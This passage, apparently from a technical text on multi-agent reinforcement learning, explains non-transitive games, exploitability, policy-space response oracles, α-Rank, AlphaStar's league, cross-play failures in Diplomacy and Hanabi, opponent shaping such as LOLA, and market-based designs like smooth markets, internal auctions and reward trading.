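Agent $v$ wins if $\phi$ is positive. In such a game, anything that helps an agent against one opponent helps it equally against all the others, so the choice of opponent doesn't affect what the agent should learn, though it can affect how fast the agent learns. The Elo ratings used in chess convert a rating gap into a probability of winning by the Bradley–Terry formula. In an even match, a small rise in rating raises the chance of winning by about a quarter of that rise. For an agent that already wins 99% of its games, the gain is only about a hundredth of the rise, which is a very weak signal for training.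 Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always about as good as the learner.

Rock, paper, scissors has no such rating. If self-play starts with an agent that always plays rock, the second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but the fourth loses to the second. Games with cycles like this are called non-transitive, and the three judges' majority votes formed the same kind of cycle.

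Balduzzi and colleagues' disc game shows the same failure with small, gradual improvements. Each agent is a point in a disc of radius 1, and the margin by which $v$ beats $w$ is $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$. An agent therefore beats every agent that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Suppose self-play starts at the edge and each round moves the agent 30 degrees clockwise along it. Each version then beats the one before by 0.5. But the eighth version, which is 210 degrees from the start, loses to the first by 0.5, and the thirteenth is at the same point as the first. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would see steady progress.

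Most games are a mixture of the two kinds. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one, in which each agent's wins and losses average out to zero. Suppose program A beats B by an average of 0.4 points a game, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1. The average margin against all three programs, counting a tie against itself, is 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. If these averages were ratings and the difference between them set the margin of each game, A would beat B by 0.1, B would beat C by 0.1, and C would lose to A by 0.2. The actual margins are each 0.3 higher, so in the cyclic part of the game A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.3.

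### What a best responder could win

Because wins over chosen opponents can mislead, researchers also measure a policy's exploitability, as in the matching pennies example. For a policy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game, it is

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v,$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is what an opponent earns on average by playing $\pi'$ against it, and $v$ is what that opponent would earn in equilibrium. Take a policy for rock, paper, scissors that shows rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against it, rock earns −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0, and a policy that always shows the same move has an exploitability of 1.

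In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use a version of this measure for any number of players. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players use the policy above, the total is 0.6. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

In a large game nobody can compute the best response to a policy, so researchers freeze the policy and train another agent to beat it. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, and it can be far below the true value. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train DORA, a program that plays a two-player version of the conquest board game Diplomacy. Although DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, an exploiter trained with a standard reinforcement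 learning method beat it 77% of the time. A second exploiter, which started from DORA's own networks and used an adapted version of its training method, won 90.5%, so the first had underestimated how exploitable DORA was.

### Policy-space response oracles

Self-play cycles through strategies partly because agents forget earlier ones. Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles, keeps every policy it has trained.

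1. Begin with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play every combination of the policies kept so far and record the average rewards in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, which gives a probability to each of that player's policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents who draw a policy from their mixtures at the start of every game.
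5. Add the new policies to the collection, and return to step 2 to fill in the missing entries of the table.

The opponents in step 4 are frozen, so the learner faces a single-agent problem and any ordinary reinforcement learning method can solve it.

The table below shows a run on rock, paper, scissors that starts from rock and uses the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table as the mixture.

| Round | Policies kept | Mixture | Exploitability of the mixture | Best response |
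|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | 1 | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | 1 | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | none gains anything |

Self-play found the same three policies in the same order, but this method still has rock and paper when it finds scissors, so it can mix all three. Lanctot and colleagues point out that rock, paper, scissors is a worst case, because the method must find every move before it reaches the equilibrium. In many larger games, an equilibrium uses only a small share of the possible policies.

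### The mixture rule decides the aim

Step 3 doesn't specify how to choose the mixture, and this choice determines the procedure's goal. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest policy, the method cycles as self-play does. If it weights all policies equally, the method becomes fictitious play. In rock, paper, scissors, equal weighting takes longer to reach scissors, because the best response to an equal mixture of rock and paper is paper again, so the method adds a second copy of paper first.

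The Nash rule wastes less time, but it leaves out any policy that has no weight in the equilibrium. In round 2 above, the new policy practised only against paper, not rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the collection at least a small probability.

In the earlier pricing game, the prices the two sellers reach depend on the rule. If both start at the joint monopoly price of 1.925, the Nash rule leads them to undercut each other as before, down towards 1.473. A rule that instead chose the pair of prices with the highest joint profit would stay at 1.925 for ever, even though each round of training would produce a strategy that undercuts it.

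Training also involves a choice between playing safely and beating weak opponents. Lanctot and colleagues compared their method, policy-space response oracles, with a neural-network version of fictitious play on six-card Leduc poker. Fictitious play eventually reached lower exploitability, but policy-space response oracles won more from a fixed set of opponents, probably because each new policy had trained specifically to find flaws in others.

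Balduzzi and colleagues propose aiming for variety. In the disc game, nothing can beat an equal mixture of three agents spaced evenly around a small circle, so the Nash rule stops adding policies, even though agents further out would beat a one-sided opponent by more. Their alternative, rectified Nash response, trains each policy with weight in the equilibrium only against the policies it beats or ties with. This pushes the agents in the disc outwards. Training against the policies that beat them would move them inwards and make them more alike.

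They tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. Dividing the coins 5–5–0 beats 2–2–6, which beats 6–0–4, which beats 5–5–0. For the same amount of training, rectified response produced the strongest populations, and self-play's final agent was the weakest. But a population of all of self-play's past agents slightly outperformed the populations from both the Nash rule and the equal-weights rule. Much of the benefit in this game may therefore come from keeping old policies.

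Training only on strengths can also miss the solution. If rock, paper, scissors has a fourth move that beats each of the others by 0.4, the only equilibrium is always to play that move. Under the rectified rule, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Rock earns an average of 0.5 against them and the fourth move earns 0.4, so training doesn't switch from rock to the fourth move. The same applies to paper and scissors. The ordinary Nash rule finds the fourth move at once, because that move earns 0.4 against the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, while the other moves earn 0. Stephen McAleer and colleagues used an example of this kind in 2020.

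### Ranking a population without one score

A developer with dozens of policies also needs to know which ones are good. Rating each policy with a single number, as Elo does, fails when the policies beat each other in a cycle, as it did for the three judges' answers.

*α-Rank* (2019) scores policies by imagining that they evolve. A population consists of $m$ copies of one policy. Now and then a copy mutates into a different policy, and copies tend to switch to whichever policy earns more. The probability that a single mutant takes over the population, as *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives it, is

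$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m \Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the mutant earns than the policy it meets, and $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. After each takeover, another mutant arrives. A policy's score is the share of time that it holds the population in the long run.

In the example with programs A, B and C, A takes 0.4 points from B when they meet, so A earns 0.8 more than B. With 50 copies and $\alpha = 1$, a mutant A takes over a population of B with probability 0.55. B takes over from C with the same probability, and C takes over from A with probability 0.18. The reverse takeovers almost never happen. In the long run, the population consists of A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. B has a higher average margin than C, but they tie here because they are equally easy to displace.

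These scores depend on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, a better policy is practically certain to take over, however small its advantage, and each program scores one third. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that the method is linked to a game-theoretic solution only as $\alpha$ grows without limit. In that limit, the population ends up in groups of policies that it cannot leave, much like the sink equilibria of Hakim and colleagues.

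According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for game research, the scores have an advantage over Nash-based rankings because they are practical to compute in general games, including those with more than two players. They can also serve as the mixture in step 3, but *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) found that this requires a new definition of best response. The policy with the highest average reward may get it from a few big wins, whereas evolution favours a policy that displaces many others, even by small margins.

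### The AlphaStar league and its successors

The best-known training population is the league that DeepMind built for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that DeepMind trained 12 agents at once for 44 days and kept frozen copies of them from different points in training. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against the opponents they tended to lose to. The other nine agents were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could be poor at most of the game, as long as it had one attack that the main agents could not yet stop. After training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder.

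Human data, as well as the league, contributed to AlphaStar's success. Training began with records of human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that it also penalised departures from human play, which helped AlphaStar explore.

Training against a population takes a lot of computation. Each new best response requires a complete training run, and with $n$ players and $K$ policies each, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries. Two players with 50 policies each need 2,500 match-ups, while seven players with only 10 each need 10 million. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version trains a fixed number of policies at the same time and keeps running averages instead of the full table, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

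Researchers were still working on these problems in 2026. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) proposes removing the simulated games, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) proposes training best responses on joint experience so that training needs less play. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a language model write each new policy as a program that a person can read.

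Language models can also be the players. In 2025 Bo Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on three-card poker and reported gains of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. These gains support using games as training material, but they do not measure how exploitable the model's poker is.

### Good only with its own partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, finding any equilibrium is a suitable goal for self-play, because the equilibria are interchangeable. When players can gain by cooperating, strategies from different equilibria may not work well together. Researchers check for this problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

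Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, in which two agents move around a small map and score a point for each tag. They repeated the training several times with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. On one map, the pair's total reward fell from 30.4 to 20.0, a loss of 34%, and on another the loss was 72%. In an apple-picking game, where agents don't need to coordinate, the loss was 0.3%. Agents trained with the parallel version of policy-space response oracles lost 5.5% and 15% on the same two laser-tag maps.

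Full Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all give their orders at the same time. In the no-press version they can't talk. An attack often needs one player's unit to support another's, and the support fails unless the two orders match exactly, so players depend on shared habits. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on this version, again with no human data, and tested programs by playing one copy of each against six copies of another. A program's score was its average share of the points, which were based on supply centres held at the end. Equally good players would average 14.3%.

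| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA easily beat SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, when DORA had six seats, but did slightly worse than average when it had only one. Two DORA runs trained with the same method each did badly among copies of the other. Weak play cannot explain both results, so the runs had apparently learned incompatible habits. The human-started program, which learned from human games before its own self-play, did very well among other programs with human habits but failed among DORAs.

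The 2022 paper looked for a way to gain strength without losing human habits. Its program, Diplodocus, maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model that imitates human players, the same kind of penalty that Munos and colleagues used for language models. The resulting policy satisfies

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitation model chooses action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the action's expected score. Suppose the imitation model chooses a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move scores 0.02 more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy chooses the unusual move 12% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$ this rises to 45%, and with $\lambda = 0.0001$ the policy practically always chooses it. During training Diplodocus treats the players as a mixture of types with different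 values of $\lambda$. In the actual game it uses a low value for itself, so it expects roughly human behaviour and responds with strong moves.

The researchers first tested the programs in games with a mixed population of earlier programs. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, against 20% for the best older program and 13% for DORA. A program with the same network design that started from human games, but then trained without a penalty for departing from human play, scored 15%. So starting from human play was not enough, and the penalty had to continue throughout training.

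They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, and nobody knew which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% over 50 games each, and DORA averaged 13%. By Elo rating, Diplodocus took first and third place among the 43 players with at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. A program that only learned a best response to the imitation model averaged 23%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the results don't show whether Diplodocus is better than that program. Bakhtin and colleagues also say the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. It is clearer that DORA's method, which beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, produced only an average player in the full game.

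### Hanabi and unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on limited hints to work out which card to play. A perfect score is 25.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play, using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with their own training partners. When the researchers paired different agents from the 12, the average fell to 2.52. The agents had developed private codes. One, for example, used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

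Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and get 1, but a stranger will match that choice only about one time in nine. The tenth lever is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one they can single out, but agents trained by self-play would never choose it.

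Their method, other-play, applies this idea by shuffling the labels that don't affect the rules, which in Hanabi are the colours. During training, each agent sees its own random relabelling of the colours, so a code that depends on a specific colour stops working. This raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while the score with training partners hardly changed. Adding a second task, in which agents predict whether their cards are playable, raised the cross-play average to 22.07.

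Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so even a high cross-play score can be a poor guide to how an agent will do with people. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) likewise describes cross-play as a proxy that takes little effort to measure, and trains one agent to play several versions of the game and to work with agents trained on other versions.

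Other-play does less well with three players. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), other-play agents average 23.98 with their training partners, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a program that imitates humans. The paper's own method, which begins with an agent that uses no conventions, scores higher with the imitation program.

A larger population might not have solved this. Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents together and did not get high cross-play scores. They conclude that such methods must fail in the lever game, because a population can agree on an arbitrary lever just as two agents can.

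### Opponents outside the population

In a two-player zero-sum game, a mixture of the population's policies is safe against every opponent if no possible policy beats it. But training can only show that one learning method failed to find a winning policy, and DORA's two exploiters won very different amounts. Balduzzi and colleagues add that a finite population may not reveal a cycle. If it contains only rock and paper, paper looks unbeatable and rock looks useless. Without further assumptions about the game, testing within the population cannot rule out a missing strategy like scissors.

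With more than two players, or with partly shared interests, even an exact equilibrium protects an agent only if the others play their parts in it. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows that strategies learned through self-play still carry over to new opponents if the game nearly splits into separate two-player contests with fixed total payoffs, and each contest is stable enough. Games that depend on conventions are far from meeting these conditions. In a tiny version of Hanabi, 30 runs of counterfactual regret minimisation settled on different conventions, and agents whose conventions differed failed to coordinate.

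Price competition does not split up this way either, because two sellers can both gain from a higher price. A pricing program trained with every rival its developer could produce may still behave quite differently with another firm's program, so researchers also pair sellers trained in separate runs.

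## Influencing other learners and changing the rules

The methods so far take the other agents' learning as given. But an agent's own behaviour affects what its opponents learn, so it can try to steer them. A designer who controls the rules can also change the rewards so that self-interested agents reach an outcome the designer has chosen.

### Looking through the opponent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea of steering an opponent's learning, now known as opponent shaping. Their method, LOLA, changes the usual learning step. Write $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for agent 1's expected return, where $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the parameters of the two agents' policies. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, moves $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1$ and treats $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent expects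 its opponent to take a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, and tries to raise the return it will get after that step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\;\approx\;V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1 .$$

The opponent's step depends on $\theta^1$, because agent 1's policy affects what pays for agent 2. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA update, where $\delta$ is agent 1's step size:

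$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

The last term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the opponent's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change. The full derivative has one more term, which Foerster and colleagues leave out.

The main test is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. In a single round the correction is zero. Agent 2 loses exactly 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 cannot influence what agent 2 learns.

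Repetition changes this. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $k$ if the opponent cooperated in the last round, and never if it defected, while agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Over a long game, their average rewards are

$$V^1=-2-ky+2y,\qquad V^2=-2-y+2ky .$$

A naive agent 1 lowers $k$, because returning a favour reduces its immediate reward. But the slope of agent 2's reward in $y$ is $2k-1$, so agent 2 learns to cooperate when $k$ is above one half. With $k=0.2$, $y=0.5$ and $\eta=0.5$, the naive gradient for $k$ is −0.5 and LOLA's correction is $0.5\times1.8\times2=1.8$, so $k$ rises. It eventually reaches 1, where agent 1 copies agent 2's last move, a policy known as tit for tat. If agent 2 learned slowly, with $\eta$ below about 0.14, the correction would be too small at the start and $k$ would fall.

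Foerster and colleagues had each agent learn five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, naive pairs averaged −1.98 a round, which is close to permanent defection. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and played tit for tat 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

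LOLA also converges to equilibrium in matching pennies. With matching step sizes, its correction produces exactly the same updates as look-ahead did in the earlier example, so the players spiral inwards.

Shoham and colleagues asked which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. The next table gives the average reward per round in the prisoner's dilemma for the agent named on the left.

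| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more against either opponent, so both players have a reason to adopt it. An agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA gets −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than LOLA itself would get. This is good evidence that LOLA is stable against other gradient rules of its kind. Foerster and colleagues did not test opponents that search more widely for a way to exploit it.

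### Extortion, arrogance and missing information

LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, which competitors don't share. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the agent fits a model to the opponent's observed moves. In their coin game, two agents on a grid each get a point for picking up any coin, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those with fitted models about 60%, so the pair's combined points per coin fell from 0.6 to 0.2.

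According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA also assumes a particular learning rule for the opponent, relies on second derivatives that are very noisy when estimated from samples, and looks only one step ahead. Several later methods address these problems. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) penalises changes in an agent's behaviour instead of its parameters, since two networks that behave identically can otherwise receive different updates. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the opponent favours actions with high Q-values, which takes much less computation.

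Advantage alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, is easier to interpret. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than its average in that situation. The method adds to agent $i$'s own advantage the opponent's advantage, weighted by how well agent $i$ has done so far:

$$A^{*}_i(t)=A_i(t)+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_i(k)\Big)A_j(t).$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and a favour would leave agent $i$ 0.3 worse off and its opponent 1 better off. If the previous round went well for agent $i$, with an advantage of 0.5, the favour scores $-0.3+0.9\times0.45=0.105$, so the agent learns to do it. If that advantage was −0.5, the favour scores −0.705. The method thus produces reciprocity without computing second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the method to investment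 and describes it as suitable for more than two agents, continuous actions and incomplete information.

Chris Lu and colleagues introduced a different method, model-free opponent shaping, in 2022. It treats the opponent's whole training as one long game. In each round of this game, the agent picks a policy, both agents play an episode, the opponent learns from it, and the agent collects its return. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a way to steer the opponent over many updates. The agent has to go through the opponent's training many times, which a developer can arrange in simulation but not with a competitor's program.

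Planning further ahead also makes extortion possible. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, an agent that sets $k=0.6$ still makes it worthwhile for the opponent to cooperate. An opponent that always cooperates gets −1.8 instead of −2, while the agent gets −0.6, more than the −1 it would get from full cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies of this kind in 2012, and Lu and colleagues' method learned one against naive learners. When two copies trained together, they cooperated. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extends the approach to language models. It finds that these models can steer learning opponents towards exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and towards coordination in the stag hunt, so the ability to shape opponents doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

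LOLA can also make things worse when both sides use it. Suppose two factories on a lake produce $x$ and $y$. Each earns 2 per unit of its own output and suffers damage equal to the square of total output, so the first factory's profit is $2x-(x+y)^2$. Naive learners settle at a total of 1, and if they split it equally, each earns nothing. A LOLA factory expands because it predicts that the other will cut back to limit the damage. This works against a naive factory, but if both factories use LOLA with $\eta=0.1$, total output settles at 1.25 and, with an equal split, each loses 0.31.

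*COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without being shaped in return. One suspected cause was inconsistency, since each LOLA agent wrongly treats the other as naive. *COLA* trains update rules that correctly predict each other, but proves that even these can push agents away from a stable resting point. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped, and blends LOLA with a version of look-ahead that anticipates the opponent's step without trying to alter it. At a total output of 1, neither factory expects the other to change its output, so look-ahead leaves them there.

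Even successful shaping benefits only the players. If the two sellers learned tit for tat in their prisoner's dilemma, they would cooperate by both charging 1.925, and their customers would pay the higher price.

### Smooth markets

A designer who can set the rules doesn't need learners to be clever about one another. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Markets*, ask which games stay predictable when every agent simply follows the gradient of its own profit. They propose a bookkeeping rule. Firm $i$ chooses parameters $w_i$ and earns

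$$\pi_i(w)=f_i(w_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}g_{ij}(w_i,w_j),\qquad g_{ij}+g_{ji}=0 .$$

The term $f_i$ depends only on firm $i$'s own choices. The term $g_{ij}$ is what firm $i$ receives from firm $j$, and firm $j$ pays exactly that amount. The "money" can be anything the agents exchange in this way, including wins and losses in self-play.

In general, these firms do not maximise any common function. The payments between firms cancel out in total profit, so a firm maximising total profit would ignore what others pay it. Matching pennies is a smooth market in which all the $f_i$ are zero.

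A pair of small games shows what the rule achieves. In the first, both firms benefit from the product of their choices:

$$\pi_1=w_1w_2-0.05\,w_1^2,\qquad \pi_2=w_1w_2-0.05\,w_2^2 .$$

This game has a potential, but if both firms start at 1 and follow their gradients, they grow without limit, because each firm's expansion makes the other want to expand further. Reversing the sign of $w_1w_2$ in $\pi_2$ turns that term into a payment from firm 2 to firm 1, and the firms then spiral in to zero.

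Write $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ for the slopes of the firms' profits in their own choices. Then $F=\tfrac12(\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2)$ measures how strongly the firms still want to move. When both follow their gradients, its rate of change in the two games is

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-0.1\,(\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2)+\xi_1\xi_2\pm\xi_1\xi_2 ,$$

with a plus sign when both firms benefit and a minus sign in the smooth market. In the smooth market the cross terms cancel, so $F$ falls until the firms stop. The firms are not trying to minimise $F$, and one firm acting alone to raise its profit can increase it. But because the cross terms always cancel in a smooth market, adding up what each firm expects from its own adjustments correctly predicts how $F$ will change.

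Balduzzi and colleagues use this to prove that a smooth market's resting points are stable exactly when they are local Nash equilibria, where no firm can gain by making a small change alone. If every firm has diminishing returns at every scale, the firms converge to a Nash equilibrium whatever their learning rates. If they have diminishing returns only at a large enough scale, the firms may cycle forever but cannot grow without limit.

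These results assume continuous time. In the example, firms that move in separate steps converge only if the step size is below about 0.2, and with larger steps they spiral outwards, as the players did in matching pennies.

Ordinary shops don't fit the definition, because competing sellers can both gain from higher prices. Counting customers as players would make the payments cancel out, but shops still wouldn't fit, because customers value the goods they buy more than the money they spend. The theory also shows where learning settles, but not whether that outcome is good for anyone.

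### An auction inside one agent

A designer who owns all the agents can set rules that make their competition serve a single goal. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) split one decision-maker into many small agents, each able to perform one action. At every step, the agents bid for the right to act. The winner receives the reward from the environment and then, in effect, sells the new state to the winner of the next auction. These payments solve the credit assignment problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward.

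They use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In one of their tests, four agents represent actions with immediate rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If every agent bids its true value, the 0.8 agent wins, pays 0.6 and keeps 0.2. It would also keep 0.2 if it bid 1, but if it bid 0.5 it would lose the auction and get nothing. If the 0.6 agent bid 0.9, it would win but pay 0.8 and lose 0.2. An agent can therefore do no better than bid its true value, whatever the others bid, and when they all do so, the most valuable action wins.

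When a task takes several steps, an agent's value includes what the next winner will pay. In the three-cell corridor, going right is worth 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one. Suppose agents bid these values, so the winner in the left cell pays 0.857. With probability 0.8 it reaches the middle cell and receives $0.9\times0.976=0.878$ from the next winner. Otherwise it stays put and receives $0.9\times0.857=0.771$. It receives 0.857 on average, so it breaks even. The bids equal the Q-values, although each agent considers only its own next transaction.

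This requires the winner to pay what it bid, which doesn't happen if the second-highest bid is lower. In the middle cell, the agent that goes left would bid only 0.793, so the agent that goes right could bid 10 and still pay 0.793. If the previous winner received the full 10, earlier agents would overvalue the middle cell, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble. If the previous winner received only 0.793, earlier agents would undervalue the cell. Giving every action at least two identical agents fixes this, because the top two bids are then equal when everyone bids truthfully.

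Chang and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is then a Nash equilibrium in which the group acts optimally, but there can be other equilibria. For example, if two agents without copies have values of 1 and 2, bids of 100 and 0 are also an equilibrium, and the agent with the lower value wins. The proof doesn't show that learners will find the truthful equilibrium, but copies help by adding competition.

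Groups without copies failed to find the best policy in a chain of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. The version that learned fastest had copies and passed back exactly what the next winner paid. In another task, agents chose among pre-trained skills to reach a green goal, and the researchers then moved the reward to a blue goal. The auction group adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills, apparently because fewer of its parameters had to change.

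### Trading rewards

The small agents in an auction inside one decision-maker have no interests of their own, which makes the problem easier. In *Stochastic Market Games*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022) consider agents with separate goals and let them trade rewards. They extend a Markov game with market actions, which agents use to make offers, and a function that moves rewards between agents who have agreed to trade.

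In a shareholder market, an agent can acquire a share in another's return. In a test called Refinery, a refining agent can consume a raw unit and earn 0.02, or refine it so that a consuming agent can earn 5. Without a market, the refiner consumes the raw unit. If the refiner holds a 10% share in the consumer's return, it earns 0.5 by refining, so both agents gain.

In an action market, an agent names an action it wants from another and pays a set price if the other takes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Schmid and colleagues found that only a negative price increased cooperation. With a price of −1.9, separate Q-learners consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 steps.

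A negative price works like a fine, because the agent that takes the named action pays the agent that named it. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, defecting gains 1, so a fine of 1.9 for defecting would deter it. But an agent can also name "cooperate" and collect 1.9 from a cooperator. The price alone therefore doesn't explain why the learners settled on cooperation.

Schmid and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents in Refinery and in a second task where agents share factory machines. The highest total reward always came with one of the markets. Action markets were harder for one of the two learning algorithms, probably because they offer many more choices. With 16 agents and five ordinary moves, an agent has 380 options in the action market, compared with 160 in the shareholder market.

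The environment enforces every trade, so nobody can cheat. Real markets need courts or software for this. Schmid and colleagues argue that voluntary trades make both parties better off if the trades don't harm outsiders. That condition fails for the two sellers. If each gave the other a half share in its profit, each would earn half of their joint profit and would want the joint monopoly price of 1.925. The trade would end the sellers' dilemma, but their customers would pay more.

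### A planner that learns to set prices

Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, use another learner to look after outsiders. In their simulated fishery, eight harvesters learn how much effort to spend catching each of four kinds of fish. Each harvester keeps the income from its own catch, but a smaller stock reduces everyone's later catches. Meanwhile, a planner learns to set prices using the same reinforcement learning method. Its reward is a weighted sum of the harvesters' income, the buyers' benefit from the fish, a penalty when stocks fall below their natural level, and a measure of fairness.

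They compare the planner's prices with market equilibrium prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and all the fish sells. The table shows the percentage change under different weights, averaged over eight training runs. A negative number in the last column means that the stocks fell less far below their natural level.

| What the planner's reward counts | Harvesters' income | Buyers' benefit | Stock shortfall |
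|---|---|---|---|
| All four goals equally | −7.4 | −7.0 | −15.3 |
| Harvesters only | −1.7 | −24.7 | −2.6 |
| Buyers only | −72.9 | +15.4 | −10.6 |
| Fish stocks only | −31.4 | +1.2 | −21.8 |

Danassis and colleagues say the planner protects the fish "essentially without compromising any of the remaining objectives". That claim understates the loss of about 7% for both harvesters and buyers, though the loss may be worth accepting if the fishery would otherwise collapse.

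They also prove that equilibrium prices can lead even a single, far-sighted harvester to fish as hard as possible, but the proof relies on buyers' budgets falling steeply. In their five-year example, budgets would have to fall that steeply every month, shrinking by a factor of more than $10^{75}$ overall. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so collapse could happen under milder conditions. Even so, the simulations are much better evidence for the planner than this example.

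The planner also needs to know every harvester's effort, the state of each stock, and the buyers' budgets and valuations. It still worked when the researchers sorted the valuations into ten broad bands or added random errors. They did not test buyers who lie to get a lower price. Such lies differ from random errors because buyers would adapt them to the planner's policy.

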